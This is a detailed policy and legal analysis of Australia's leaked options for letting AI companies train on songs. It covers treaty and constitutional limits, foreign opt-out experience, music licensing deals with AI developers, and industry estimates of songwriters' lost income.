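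An opt-out helps the government most at this step. A publisher that wants to sell AI licences could opt its catalogue out and keep selling them, so the exception would apply only where nobody was trying to sell. That describes a newspaper with its own website reasonably well, but it fits songs badly because most copies of a lyric sit on sites the publisher does not control. If the opt-out does not work for songs, the exception competes directly with the publishers' licences.

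The panel found that an exception causes **unreasonable prejudice** when it causes, or could cause, an unreasonable loss of income, so payment can affect whether an exception passes. When governments revised Berne in Stockholm in 1967, their official report gave the example of photocopying in industrial firms, which might be acceptable on a fairly large scale if authors received equitable remuneration. That reasoning could support the collective payment option, but not the quota option, at least for a songwriter outside the deals, who would receive nothing.

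According to Copyright Agency, Australia's statutory licence for education excludes uses that would unreasonably prejudice an owner in a way that compensation does not address, such as using Indigenous cultural material without following the protocols that First Nations people have set. Parliament could write the same exclusion into an AI scheme. A company that collects millions of songs would then need a way to recognise the ones it had to leave out.

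Other countries' practice also helps the government. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including companies, copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access and the owner has not reserved the rights. All 27 member states belong to the Berne Convention, and no government has challenged the rule at the WTO. The lack of a challenge is weak evidence that the rule is legal, since many of the governments that might complain have exceptions of their own. The directive also makes its exception subject to the three-step test, so European judges could still find that some kinds of training fail it. The European example makes an Australian opt-out defensible but does not guarantee that a WTO panel would accept one.

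Nordic countries have used extended collective licensing for even longer, since the 1960s. The 2019 directive permits it if the collecting society represents a good number of owners in the field, treats non-members equally, publicises the licence and lets owners leave easily at any time. An owner can usually leave by writing to the society. If Australia adopted these safeguards and let owners opt out by letter instead of having to use digital protection, the treaty argument against the collective payment option would become fairly weak. "Clear violation" describes the quota better, though "probable violation" would be safer even there.

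### Foreign owners and the fund

The Digital Creators Coalition also objects that a fund that paid only Australians would break the trade agreement, which generally requires Australia to treat American copyright owners as well as it treats its own, a principle known as national treatment. That seems right if companies paid into the fund for permission to copy American songs too. The Good Ancestors permit has the same problem because, according to the article in The Strategist, it would include "an opt-out for Australian rights holders". If American or British songwriters could not opt out as well, Australia would be giving foreign songs less protection than local ones.

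The government could solve this by opening the fund and the opt-out to everyone. But most of the world's music is not Australian, so a fund that complied with the treaties would send much of its money overseas. Ministers would find that harder to present as a benefit for Australian artists.

The coalition also says the proposals would interfere with the contractual freedom that the trade agreement protects. This argument is less convincing, because under an extended licence a songwriter could still sell or license the copyright to anyone, though a buyer might pay less for it.

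A songwriter could not sue the government under any of these treaties. A treaty changes Australian law only when Parliament passes a law to give effect to it, and judges must apply a clear statute even if it puts Australia in breach of a treaty. Enforcement would depend on another government, and that can achieve little. In the bars dispute, the United States lost but kept its exemption and paid $3.3 million to cover three years of European losses.

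Trade retaliation by Washington would be more serious, but the American government would have to weigh the interests of its AI companies against those of its songwriters. Paying copyright owners might not satisfy Washington. According to the coalition, the United States strongly opposed an Indian proposal for a statutory licence under which AI companies would have paid for training.

### Property and "just terms"

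Section 51(xxxi) of the Australian Constitution gives the federal Parliament power to make laws for "the acquisition of property on just terms". The High Court also reads these words as a limit, so a law that acquires property on unjust terms is generally invalid. The limit applies even if a private company receives the property, and foreign owners can rely on it.

In November 2026, Rod Sims, a former chair of Australia's competition regulator, told regional newspaper publishers that overseas owners could challenge either leaked option as an acquisition of property without just terms, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026). UA.News' *Albanese electorate artists oppose AI opt-out model* reports that opposition senators and music industry representatives have given a similar warning about opt-outs. Neither article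 discusses the High Court's decisions, which are less encouraging for copyright owners than the warnings suggest.

An owner who challenged the law would have little trouble showing that copyright is property, but would find it harder to show that somebody had acquired it. In *JT International v Commonwealth* (2012), tobacco companies argued that the law on plain cigarette packets had taken their trademarks. They could no longer use their logos on packets, but they lost because nobody else had gained any property as a result. An exception would give AI companies the freedom to copy songs, and the owner would have to show that this freedom counts as property.

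The High Court considered a related question in *Australian Tape Manufacturers v Commonwealth* (1993). In 1989 Parliament had made it lawful for people to tape music at home for private use, and required sellers of blank tapes to pay a royalty, which a collecting society would share among copyright owners. The tape manufacturers sued, and the court struck down the royalty by four votes to three.

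The majority found that the royalty in the case was really a tax. Under section 55 of the Constitution, a law that imposes a tax may deal with nothing else, and Parliament had put this one in the Copyright Act. The ruling therefore does not show that levies in general are unconstitutional, though people sometimes cite it as proof. Parliament could avoid the problem by imposing an AI levy in a separate Act. Good Ancestors proposes that the fee for its permit go into consolidated revenue, the government's general account, where the Constitution requires taxes to go.

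The majority's comments on home taping are more awkward for publishers. Legalising it reduced copyright owners' rights, but the judges did not regard that as an acquisition of property, because Parliament had given people in general the freedom to do something that used to infringe copyright. On that reasoning, even an exception with no payment to songwriters might survive a constitutional challenge.

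Publishers could reply that a few companies building commercial products differ from teenagers with cassette recorders. This reply is strongest against the quota, which would give the freedom to copy only to companies that had signed enough deals. A right that the law gives to named or qualifying companies looks more like a licence, and so more like property, than a freedom it gives to everyone. The collective payment option also resembles a licence, but the company would pay for it, and a fair payment could satisfy the requirement of just terms.

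The other music case concerned the caps on what radio stations pay to broadcast recordings. A commercial station pays no more than 1 per cent of its gross revenue, and the ABC no more than half a cent a year for each person in Australia. In *Phonographic Performance Company of Australia v Commonwealth* (2012), record labels argued that the caps had taken property they held in recordings from before the Copyright Act 1968 came into force. All the judges rejected the claim. The 1968 Act had ended the older rights and created new ones that were subject to the caps from the beginning, so the caps had not taken anything from the labels' copyright under the Act.

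On this reasoning, a constitutional challenge to an AI training exception would protect back catalogues better than future songs. Cave's copyright in "Into My Arms" arose in the 1990s without such an exception, so a new one would cut down an existing right. A songwriter who wrote a song after the change would receive a copyright that already included the exception, and would have much less to complain about.

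Publishers would also have to address what "just terms" means. The court requires fairness between the owner and the community, so the payment can be lower than the price the owner would have insisted on. A rate set by the Copyright Tribunal might be enough, but no payment at all would not be. If the quota did acquire property, songwriters outside the deals would therefore have a strong case.

Even then, Parliament can do what it has often done and add a clause entitling the owner to reasonable compensation if the law turns out to acquire property on unjust terms. It put such a clause in the Copyright Act in 2004, when it gave performers a share of the copyright in some existing recordings. A similar clause would probably keep an AI exception valid, and a publisher that won its case would receive a payment instead of the right to refuse.

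The constitutional objection is therefore a real risk to the quota as it applies to existing songs, and a smaller risk to the collective payment option. In both High Court cases, music owners ended up with less money than they had hoped for.

### Phelan's 62 countries

Phelan told Guardian Australia that 62 countries had considered changing their copyright rules. IBTimes UK paraphrases Phelan as saying that the other 61 had neither added a "new" exception for commercial text and data mining nor weakened owners' exclusive rights in the way Phelan described. The article does not name the countries or define "new", and whether the claim is true depends heavily on that definition.

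Several places already let companies mine copyrighted work:

| Place | What the law allows | Does it cover commercial use? | Can owners opt out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, since 2019 | Uses that are not for enjoying the work, unless they unreasonably prejudice the owner | Yes | No |
| EU, under a 2019 directive | Text and data mining by anyone with lawful access | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore, since 2021 | "Computational data analysis" by anyone with lawful access | Yes | No, and a contract cannot forbid it |
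| United Kingdom, since 2014 | Computer analysis for research | No | No |

If Phelan was counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, all of these are too old to contradict him. Poland, however, was late in implementing the EU directive, and its new commercial exception came into force only in September 2024, five years after the decision behind it. Phelan could fairly leave Poland out, but he would need to say so.

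The Digital Creators Coalition is more careful, acknowledging that "a small number of countries" have exceptions for AI training. It says that far more have rejected proposals to weaken copyright, and that Australia is "virtually alone" in pursuing its current ones. Eleonora Rosati, a professor of intellectual property law at Stockholm University who was not campaigning for either side, gives a similar account in *Corrected oral evidence* (2025), from the Communications and Digital Committee of Britain's House of Lords. She says that only a handful of jurisdictions have adopted mining exceptions in the past decade or so, and that developers need a licence in most countries.

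Another weakness of Phelan's comparison is that he judged the other 61 countries by what they had enacted and Australia by what it was considering. As of early December 2026, Australia had not enacted an exception either. It was one of 62 countries that had considered the idea, and it would become the outlier only if it enacted one.

Recent decisions elsewhere mostly favour the publishers. The coalition lists Chile, Colombia, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom as places that considered weakening copyright for AI training and then decided against it. Hong Kong is the most useful comparison of the first three, because its government proposed an exception covering commercial use in 2024 and at first seemed determined to proceed. Creative First, a website that argues for copyright owners, cites Hong Kong and Albanese's "theft" speech as evidence of a turn against such exceptions.

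In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed a mandatory licence that would let AI companies train on any work they had lawfully accessed. The companies would pay royalties through a central body, and copyright owners could not refuse. The coalition reports that India has not moved forward with the plan, and quotes the Indian technology association Nasscom as warning that legislation could displace private deals "that are quietly working". The quotation is misleading about Nasscom's position. Nasscom dissented from the plan because it wanted a text and data mining exception, which the coalition would like even less than a mandatory licence.

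The Indian plan is the foreign plan most similar to the collective payment option, although Australian copyright owners would be able to opt out. Copyright owners opposed the Indian plan because they wanted to be able to refuse, and technology companies opposed it because they did not want to pay. An Australian government that adopted paid collective licensing as a compromise could also face opposition from both groups.

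### How Britain dropped its opt-out

In December 2024, the British government proposed a copyright exception for AI training that would let rights holders opt out. This was one of four options in its consultation. *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay for the creativity*, an article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, describes the other three: leaving the law alone, strengthening copyright so that companies needed a licence in every case, or creating a broad exception with few or no restrictions. Ministers said at the outset that they preferred the opt-out, and presented it as a compromise.

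Musicians opposed the UK government's proposal. IBTimes UK describes a campaign fronted by Paul McCartney, Elton John and Dua Lipa, and a silent album that more than 1,000 musicians released in February 2025. The Ivors Academy, which represents British songwriters, said that 88 per cent of respondents wanted stronger copyright. Because people chose whether to respond, that figure reflects how well creators mobilised as much as what the public thought.

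On 18 March 2026 Britain's Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, said that the government no longer favoured the opt-out, which creative industries had "overwhelmingly rejected". The announcement accompanied a 125-page report that Parliament had required. Stephens, in *Copyright and AI Training*, a sympathetic account of the creators' campaign, says that ministers had been retreating for some time. They did not rule the opt-out out for good, and the trade body UK Music asked them to promise not to revive it. Britain has therefore not decided how it will treat AI training.

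Australian campaigners can reasonably use Britain as a warning to ministers, but the two countries' proposals differ in important ways. The British exception involved no payment, whereas both Australian options involve some. The British plan did promise more transparency about training data, and press accounts of the Australian slides mention no such promise.

British ministers announced their preference and then had to defend it in public for more than a year, whereas Australian ministers began by siding with creators. When Rowland ruled out a text and data mining exception in October 2025, she said the decision gave creators certainty, so the leaked slides looked like a broken promise even though the government had adopted neither option. But the payments let Australian ministers argue that creators will earn something, which their British counterparts could not.

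Britain also started with a narrow exception for non-commercial research, and Rosati told the Lords that no court had yet tested it. Australia has no specific exception like it, so a university project that might be lawful in Britain would have to rely on fair dealing. Australian researchers therefore have a better case for reform than commercial developers do, and Parliament could help the researchers without adopting either of the leaked options.

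### Opt-outs in Europe

Campaigners on both sides cite the EU, the largest jurisdiction where companies may mine copyrighted works commercially unless the owners object. In the October letter released by News/Media Alliance, the signatories told Albanese that European experience showed opt-outs "don't work in practice". The evidence is less conclusive than they claimed, though little of it is encouraging.

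An owner must reserve the rights "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for works online. Courts have disagreed about what qualifies. Rosati told the Communications and Digital Committee in November 2025 that courts in Hungary and the Netherlands favoured a machine-readable signal such as robots.txt, while courts in Germany and Denmark had accepted a sentence in ordinary language because modern software can read one.

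The German position changed a few weeks later. A photographer had sued LAION, the nonprofit that compiled the song list Phelan cited, over an earlier dataset of images. In December 2025 an appeal court in Hamburg ruled against the photographer, whose objection appeared as a notice in plain English on a picture agency's website. The court found that the notice had not been machine-readable when LAION copied the photograph in 2021. More than five years after the EU adopted its directive, the law firm Ashurst wrote that there was still no standard method of opting out.

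Large music organisations have tried to avoid the problem by opting out whole catalogues. The French collecting society Sacem announced an opt-out for its repertoire in October 2023. In May 2024 Sony Music Group, which includes Sony's publishing business, wrote to more than 700 AI developers and streaming services to opt out its own. For songs this is far more sensible than marking each copy, but it is unclear whether a public announcement or a letter counts as "machine-readable". Songwriters without a publisher also have no legal department to send such letters for them.

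Robots.txt works much less well for songs because a publisher cannot set the file for the lyrics sites and video platforms that carry its songs. Compliance is also voluntary. Dubbo Photo News' *In defence of media copyright* says that fewer than 40 per cent of the world's most visited domains use the file. That figure covers all kinds of websites and does not show how many owners wanted to opt out, but it suggests that even well-resourced organisations do not reliably use the standard tool.

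An opt-out that applied to a song wherever it appeared would work better. The music industry already gives songs and recordings identifying codes, and matching software can recognise a recording from its sound. A publisher could enter its catalogue in a public register once, and companies would have to check their training data against it before use. Matching is harder for live versions, covers and lyrics with mistakes. A register would also revive the formality argument, since registering a work is exactly what Berne's drafters had in mind.

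Owners also need to know whether companies obey. The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. As Rosati pointed out, owners see the summary only after training has finished, when it is too late to keep a song out of that model.

Supporters of opt-outs hope they will encourage licensing, because a company that wants a reserved work has to pay for it. Alina Trapova, a lecturer at University College London, told the same committee that it was too early to know whether they had. AI companies and copyright owners had been signing deals, but the terms were confidential. A company might have signed because of European opt-outs, because of American lawsuits, or because it wanted good material. Trapova was also concerned that nobody could see how much of the money reached artists and composers. The growth of licensing in Europe since 2019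 is therefore poor evidence for the opt-out or for the claim that it has destroyed the market.

### Whether one permissive country is enough

Foreign music companies have lobbied Canberra because whether copying a song is lawful depends on the law of the place where the copying happens. The Productivity Commission's *Regulating AI the right way* notes that this limits Australia's influence over training overseas. But if Australian law allowed a company to copy songs on a server in Sydney, the company could copy British, American and Nigerian songs there as well as Australian ones, then offer the finished model worldwide.

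Victoria Oakley, who runs IFPI, the global trade body for record labels, said in a Guardian interview, "You just need one safe harbour." From there, Oakley said, a company could train on the whole world's music (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Global music industry body warns Australia against weakening AI copyright law*). Sims made the same argument, saying that Australia could become a "tax haven" for AI companies. The comparison fits in that a tax haven also collects a modest fee for helping companies avoid larger bills elsewhere.

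Oakley's argument is largely correct about the law on copying. It is less clear why Australia would make such a difference, because Japan and Singapore already have permissive rules. If one safe harbour were enough, AI companies would have had what they needed since 2019. Yet they have trained most of their large models in the United States, where they face billions of dollars in claims. Companies evidently also care about electricity, land, chips and staff. Singapore is short of electricity and land, and Japan's exception does not cover uses that unreasonably prejudice copyright owners. Australia could offer both land and electricity along with legal certainty, so its decision might matter more than Singapore's did, but that argument is as much about data centres as about copyright.

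Training a model in a permissive country also does not guarantee that it will be lawful elsewhere. The Munich court that ruled against Suno treated memorised songs inside a model as copies, and forbade further copying in the United States. A model trained in Sydney that could reproduce German songs might face a similar ruling. The EU's AI Act may reach further, because it requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to have a policy for respecting European opt-outs, apparently wherever they train the models. Rosati told the Lords that, on one reading, this could make the European opt-out a global standard, and that a model trained under looser rules might be unusable in a market of half a billion people. She added that nobody had yet applied the provision.

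English law is more favourable to AI companies for now, because the High Court rejected Getty's argument that a model trained abroad was an infringing copy. A developer relying on an Australian exception could therefore sell its model in England with some confidence, though with less in Germany.

The Digital Creators Coalition warned Albanese that foreign restrictions might prevent companies from exporting models trained in Australia to the EU and the United States. If that is right, few companies would pay to train in Australia, and the country could do little to launder infringement for the rest of the world. If Oakley is right, the models would sell abroad and foreign songwriters would bear part of the cost. Both outcomes are unlikely to happen to the same model in the same market.

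## Evidence on licensing and lost income

In July 2026 Damian Rinaldi of AMPAL said that licensing was "already working". Three months later Jeffrey Bleich of Anthropic told the Joint Select Committee, "You can't license the entire internet." Both could be right, because Rinaldi was talking about songs and Bleich about everything a general-purpose model learns from. The evidence mostly supports Rinaldi when the buyer makes a music generator, but there is much less sign of a working market when the buyer makes a chatbot.

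### Deals with music generators

Companies that sell AI-generated music began signing licences with large publishers and labels in the second half of 2025. These are some of the best-known deals from then to January 2026:

| Deal | Announced | Songs | Recordings | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs with Kobalt and Merlin | August 2025 | Yes, from Kobalt | Yes, from Merlin | Music generator |
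| Songfox with Stim | September 2025 | Yes | No | Song generator |
| Udio with Universal | October 2025 | Yes | Yes | Music generator |
| Udio with Warner | November 2025 | Yes | Yes | Music generator |
| Klay with Universal, Sony and Warner | November 2025 | Yes | Yes | Service for reshaping existing songs |
| Suno with Warner | November 2025 | Apparently, if the writer agrees | Yes | Music generator |
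| Nvidia with Universal | January 2026 | Unclear | Apparently | Model that analyses music |

Merlin negotiates for independent record labels, and Stim is Sweden's counterpart to APRA AMCOS. Stim's deal with the start-up Songfox is the closest precedent for what an Australian collecting society could offer, because it is a voluntary collective licence that covers only songs.

A licence can also protect songwriters by controlling what a model produces, which a fund that only distributed money would not do. The Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) describes safeguards in the ElevenLabs deal that bar users from putting artists' names, song or album titles, or substantial parts of a lyric into their prompts.

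Several of these licensing deals followed lawsuits by Universal and Warner against Udio, and by Warner against Suno. The deals therefore support the Digital Creators Coalition's argument that a right to refuse makes companies improve their offers. They are weaker evidence that a company will seek a licence without the threat of a lawsuit. The parties have kept the prices confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether songwriters did well.

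Individual songwriters have made deals too. According to CISAC, Tushar Apte, an APRA member based in Los Angeles, told senators in 2025 about licensing part of a catalogue to AI platforms. ARIA (2025) said many major music licensing deals already existed, but it named none.

### Why chatbot developers have not bought songs

None of the deals in the table licenses songs to train a general-purpose chatbot. Nvidia, which also makes general-purpose models, comes closest, but its work with Universal concerns a specialised music model. Google said that agreements with partners covered some of the material used to develop Lyria 3, but Lyria 3 is a music generator and Google did not name the partners.

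The lawsuits suggest that the two best-known chatbot developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, had no licence for many famous songs. The publishing arms of Universal, Sony and Warner have all sued Anthropic over lyrics, which they would probably not have done if Anthropic had bought the rights. When GEMA sued OpenAI over nine German lyrics, OpenAI relied on a copyright exception rather than a licence.

These developers do pay for other kinds of work. The Productivity Commission lists OpenAI's agreements with News Corp and Time, Meta's with the picture agency Shutterstock, and Microsoft's with the academic publisher Informa. The only music deal on its list is the one with ElevenLabs.

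The Commission found that developers tend to seek a licensing deal when the owner has blocked access to a work, for instance with a paywall, or when they want their model to reproduce it word for word. Music publishers can rarely block access to lyrics the way a newspaper can lock its website. They have more to sell when developers want word-for-word reproduction, since people ask chatbots for lyrics. But a developer could pay for the right to display lyrics and still claim that it needed no permission to train on them.

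### The "four years" claim

APRA AMCOS told the Joint Select Committee that no major AI platform had asked to license copyright material in Australia in four years. That claim covers every copyright owner in the country, but a music society can only vouch for its own dealings. OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, which owns The Australian and several big-city tabloids, looks like a counterexample. The claim can be true only if a deal with the American parent company does not count as licensing "in Australia".

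In a separate statement about OpenAI, APRA AMCOS complained of "not one phone call". This claim is narrower and easier to believe, because the society would know who had called. The companies' own testimony makes it more plausible. According to a Russian-language news report, *Google и OpenAI требуют от Австралии обойти авторское право* (2026), Google's government relations manager told the inquiry that AI could not develop if companies needed everyone's permission in advance. The report adds that most of the companies had declined to make deals with creative agencies because clearing individual works was too complicated.

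Developers that train abroad have had little reason to ask the society for a licence, so four years without a call does not show whether its licences would work.

Dean Ormston, the society's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that the solution existed and "What's missing is a phone call." The Music's *APRA AMCOS On Tech Companies & AI* dates the hearing to 30 September 2025. German experience suggests that a call would not be enough. In September 2024 GEMA published terms for an AI licence that asked for 30 per cent of a provider's net income. OpenAI and Suno did not take the licence, and GEMA sued them both within about four months of publishing the terms. Publishing an offer was not enough to create a market, though the price may have been too high.

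Approaching APRA AMCOS might not secure every right an AI developer needs either, because the society can license only the rights its members have given it. Permission to play a song on the radio does not include permission to copy it into a training dataset, and a large publisher might prefer to negotiate training rights itself. Jaime Gough, the chair of AMCOS, told the same hearing that large licensing deals were everyday business, and that YouTube and Spotify had also resisted licensing when they entered Australia. That history is encouraging, but a chatbot can be useful to its customers without any particular song, whereas YouTube and Spotify had to play particular songs to Australian listeners.

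### Anthropic's "long tail"

Anthropic has argued against relying on licences with varying force. Its mildest argument concerns the "long tail" of smaller owners and appears in the Treasury briefing note released under freedom of information law, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty*. *No free pass for AI*, by the law firm Hamilton Locke, describes the company's difficulty as commercial. Bleich went further before the committee, calling it "technically impossible" to license every piece of content needed for training, according to Neely (2026), in *Technically impossible*. Neely, a technology adviser in Sydney, replied that "impossible" usually means "expensive for us".

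Licensing ordinary web pages would be expensive. The Productivity Commission cites an estimate of more than 200 million active websites. Many pages do not identify the copyright owner, and there is no register of owners to check. Each site is also worth almost nothing to a developer, because removing it would barely change the model. Suppose, hypothetically, that it cost A$50 to find each site's owner and agree terms, and that each owner then received 10 cents. For 200 million sites, the developer would spend A$10 billion on finding owners and agreeing terms, and pay them A$20 million.

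Developers could not easily do without these pages. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, estimates that it supplies 70 to 90 per cent of the training text for many language models. A language model trained only on licensed books, newspapers and songs would therefore lack most of the usual training text.

The long tail of small owners does not explain why Anthropic has no licence from the biggest publishers, though. Anthropic says it can negotiate with large owners, and Universal, Sony and Warner are the largest in music. The argument supports some special rule for owners whom nobody can find, but it gives much less support to the quota option, which would also cover songs by writers whom a company could easily have found.

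A rule that covered only the long tail would be hard to write. The Commission considered limiting an exception to open web material but doubted that this would work, because the same piece often appears both on the open web and in a format that owners sell. For example, if a fan copies the lyrics of a Kobalt song onto a blog, an exception for blogs would let a developer take them from there, even though the song remains in Kobalt's catalogue.

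Smaller models may not need the long tail of minor sources, such as recipe blogs. Neely mentions Trellis Data, an Australian start-up that says it builds competitive models without needing weaker copyright law. Neely thinks Trellis and Bleich could both be right, since a company can license the material for a narrow, commercially useful model even if it cannot license enough for a leading general-purpose one. The music deals fit this pattern, because a music generator needs a large catalogue of songs but not recipe blogs.

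New tools might make it cheaper to license web pages. The internet security company Cloudflare is developing a way for websites to charge AI companies each time their software collects a page. Big platforms can also include a right to sublicense in their terms of service, as Reddit has done. The Commission was unsure how well such tools would keep out companies that did not want to pay.

Licences from platforms or their users would work better for blog posts than for songs. Someone who posts a Kylie Minogue lyric on Reddit does not own it, so neither that person nor Reddit can license it. YouTube lets its users decide whether outside developers may train on their videos, but a user who uploads a cover version has no right to make that choice for the songwriter.

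### Why songs are easier to license, and who falls outside

The music industry has already solved much of the problem of finding owners. To pay royalties, publishers and collecting societies keep records of who wrote each song and what share each writer owns. APRA AMCOS represented 124,000 songwriters, composers and publishers in 2025. It also has agreements with foreign societies, so a café in Melbourne can play songs from around the world without asking each songwriter for permission. If its members and the foreign societies gave APRA AMCOS the necessary rights, a developer training AI models in Australia could license a very large share of the world's songs in one place.

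Such a licence would not cover songwriters who have not joined a society. Some are amateurs who put their songs online and never expected royalties. Others belong to communities whose traditional songs have no single author who could join. Co-written songs would also be difficult to license, because in Australia one owner generally cannot license a jointly owned copyright without the others. If an APRA AMCOS member wrote a song with a friend who never joined, the society could license the member's share, but the developer would still need the friend's agreement.

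A developer of a music generator could leave these songs out and still train on millions of others, though it would lose some variety. Unaffiliated songwriters would not be paid, but their songs would not be used against their wishes, which is how AMPAL thinks the law should work. The developer's main difficulty would be recognising which songs to omit, especially unregistered lyrics scattered among billions of web pages.

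Joining a society is free, but the Commission doubts that many owners of small websites would sign up for tiny payments. The same may be true of hobbyist songwriters. The benefit to them of an extended collective licence would depend on how much money reached them, and the Commission thinks the administration could be daunting. For the open web, the administrator might have to keep records on hundreds of millions of sites and divide payments among millions of owners. The job would be much smaller for songs alone, because APRA AMCOS already does most of it.

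### What the Productivity Commission recommended

In its interim report, the Productivity Commission asked whether Australia needed a text and data mining exception. Its final report, released in December 2025, advised the government to let licensing markets "develop without interference". ARIA welcomed this as confirmation that nothing currently justified changing copyright law or intervening to assist licensing.

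ARIA's reading is fair for music. The Productivity Commission divided training material into three groups: work that anyone may use freely; books, music, films and similar work whose owners are easy to find; and material from the many websites whose owners are hard to find. It concluded that the law did not need to change for the second group, because developers could get a lot of material through relatively few deals. It did not conclude this about the third group, and said it was unclear whether a market for that material would ever emerge.

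The Commission recommended that the government wait three years and monitor three issues: licensing of open web material, the effect of AI on creators' royalties, and the limits that foreign courts set on copyright exceptions. If these remained unresolved, the government could set up an independent review. The Commission considered an exception premature, partly because repealing it might not undo the harm, since a model trained under it would retain what it had learned for as long as it was in use.

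The Commission was also cautious about the economic benefits. Nobody had modelled how a change in Australian copyright law would affect investment in AI training. A study for the United Kingdom had estimated that a commercial exception would raise related investment by £0.8 billion to £1.8 billion, which the Commission called "very modest" for an economy of that size. It said removing the copyright barrier might be necessary to attract training, but electricity costs and skilled workers would matter too.

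Publishers take a risk in citing the report, because the Commission did not rule out the schemes they oppose. It said policymakers could consider a statutory or collective licence if unpaid training significantly reduced creators' incomes over the next several years. If incomes kept growing and the legal uncertainty cleared, an exception might be appropriate, though AMPAL dislikes both options. The Commission's advice on timing still helps the publishers, because the government showed copyright owners its "AI on Australian Terms" slides nine months into the three years the Commission had recommended. A quota would also interfere directly in the market, which the Commission wanted to leave alone.

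### The survey of songwriters

The estimates of lost income matter because the Commission's next step would depend on creators' incomes. The most widely cited Australian figures come from *AI and Music* (2024), which the German consultancy Goldmedia wrote for APRA AMCOS. Goldmedia reviewed existing research, interviewed eight people and surveyed APRA AMCOS members online between 31 May and 20 June 2024. It received 4,274 responses from a membership of more than 119,000, or about 3.6 per cent.

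APRA AMCOS later said that 97 per cent of its members demanded "consent, credit and compensation", in a release that CISAC republished. The survey did not find that. These are its results:

| Statement | Respondents who agreed |
|---|---|
| Policymakers should pay more attention to AI and copyright | 97% |
| AI providers should have to disclose the copyrighted works they train on | 96% |
| AI companies must ask owners' permission before using their works | 95% |
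| Owners should share commercially when AI companies train on their works | 93% |

The 97 per cent wanted attention from politicians. At most 93 per cent can have wanted permission, disclosure and payment together, because only 93 per cent wanted payment. The figure could be as low as 84 per cent if nobody rejected more than one of the three demands. The society weakened a strong result by misquoting it, since even 84 per cent would be a very large majority.

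The low response rate is a more serious problem. Songwriters who worry about AI were probably more likely to answer a survey about it, so the results may not represent the other 96 per cent of members. Still, 38 per cent of respondents had used AI in their work, and 54 per cent agreed that it could support human creativity, although 82 per cent feared that it could stop music creators from making a living. Agreement that companies should ask permission also does not show how many songwriters would accept a guaranteed payment if they could not have both, which is the question the leaked options raise.

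### The A$519 million projection

Goldmedia estimated that generative AI could cost music creators in Australia and New Zealand a total of A$519 million between 2024 and 2028. It used the society's internal data to compare creators' expected revenue with what they would have earned without generative AI. It projected that 23 per cent of their revenue, or A$227 million, would be at risk in 2028.

The same APRA AMCOS release describes the A$519 million as 23 per cent of creators' revenue, but that percentage applies only to 2028. It implies that creators would otherwise have earned about A$987 million that year. Five years at that level would come to A$4.9 billion, of which A$519 million is about 11 per cent. The share would be somewhat higher if revenue started lower and grew, but still far below 23 per cent.

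The release also attributes the loss to AI platforms operating without licences. Goldmedia expected the loss to come from customers replacing music by people with AI-generated music, especially where the substitution was easy. A company that needs background music for a training video might generate it instead of paying a composer, who would lose the job whether or not the generator's maker had a licence. Licence fees could make up some of the loss, but a licensed generator from Udio may compete with songwriters just as much as an unlicensed one. The A$519 million is therefore not an estimate of what AI companies owe for past training.

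The result depends mainly on how often customers make that switch. If they switch half as often as Goldmedia assumed, the loss roughly halves. The report also used market research from 2023 to forecast that worldwide revenue from generative AI in music would grow by about 60 per cent a year, from A$430 million in 2023 to more than A$4.5 billion in 2028. Forecasts for such a young industry can easily be too high or too low.

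Other studies produced similar percentages. Goldmedia had earlier projected, in a study for the German and French collecting societies GEMA and Sacem, that 27 per cent of creators' revenue would be at risk in 2028. GEMA's *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* describes a worldwide study by another consultancy, PMP Strategy, which put the figure for music at 24 per cent. The similarity is less convincing because two of the three estimates came from Goldmedia, and collecting societies or their global confederation paid for all three. All three are also projections, so their agreement is not evidence that the losses have happened.

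The Productivity Commission considered the APRA AMCOS and worldwide projections in December 2025 and found it "still uncertain" whether AI would raise or lower creators' incomes. AI might help songwriters work faster, and higher incomes across the economy might increase demand for music. At the September 2025 hearing, Leah Flanagan of APRA AMCOS described significant growth in the music community over the previous five years, including higher earnings for artists such as King Stingray and Budjerah. This growth does not refute Goldmedia's projection either, because incomes can grow and still be lower than they would have been without AI. Nearly 44 per cent of the projected loss falls in 2028, so a small effect by the end of 2026 would also be consistent with the projection.

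Royalty records could provide a better test of whether AI is replacing human music. If it is, payments for advertising and library music should fall first, while payments for songs performed at concerts should stay steady. APRA AMCOS could publish the trends for each category without revealing any songwriter's income. A widening gap between these categories would be more persuasive than another forecast, though economists would still have to rule out other causes, such as a weak advertising market.

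### What a fund might pay: an illustration

AI companies have proposed paying into a fund for creators every year, according to So. Publishers object that payment does not replace permission, but the amount would also matter to songwriters. The Nelson Meers Foundation's *AI companies want to water down Australia’s copyright laws* puts the fund's reported value at A$350 million a year for all kinds of creative work. Nobody has published rules for dividing it, so the following figures are illustrative, not a forecast.

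If music received A$100 million and an administrator shared it equally among the 12.3 million tracks in the LAION dataset, each track would earn about A$8. The 182 Minogue tracks that Open Forum reported in that dataset would earn about A$1,480 in total. Songwriters would receive only part of this. If the owners of songs and recordings split the money evenly, a song with two writers would earn each of them about A$2 before any publisher took a share.

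Other ways of dividing the same A$100 million produce very different results:

| Method | Favoured tracks | All other tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | A$8.13 each | A$8.13 each |
| By use, if 1 per cent of tracks account for 90 per cent of use | A$732 each for 123,000 tracks | A$0.82 each |
| By bargaining power, if large owners of 4 million tracks secure A$80 million | A$20 each for 4 million tracks | A$2.41 each |
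| Through deals with those large owners only | A$25 each for 4 million tracks | Nothing |

Sharing the money by use would favour hits. The 182 Minogue tracks would earn about A$133,000 if all of them were in the top 1 per cent, and about A$150 if none were. "Use" would also be difficult to define. A streaming service can count how often people play a song, but a developer may train on every track the same number of times, and nobody can yet reliably measure how much one song contributed to a chatbot's answer. An administrator would probably have to use streaming or radio figures, so the largest payments would go to songwriters who already earn the most.

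Bargaining power matters because a large publisher can threaten to withhold a catalogue that a company wants, but a songwriter with ten little-known songs cannot. A collecting society could reduce these differences by negotiating one price for all its members and publishing how it divides the money. The last row resembles the quota option.

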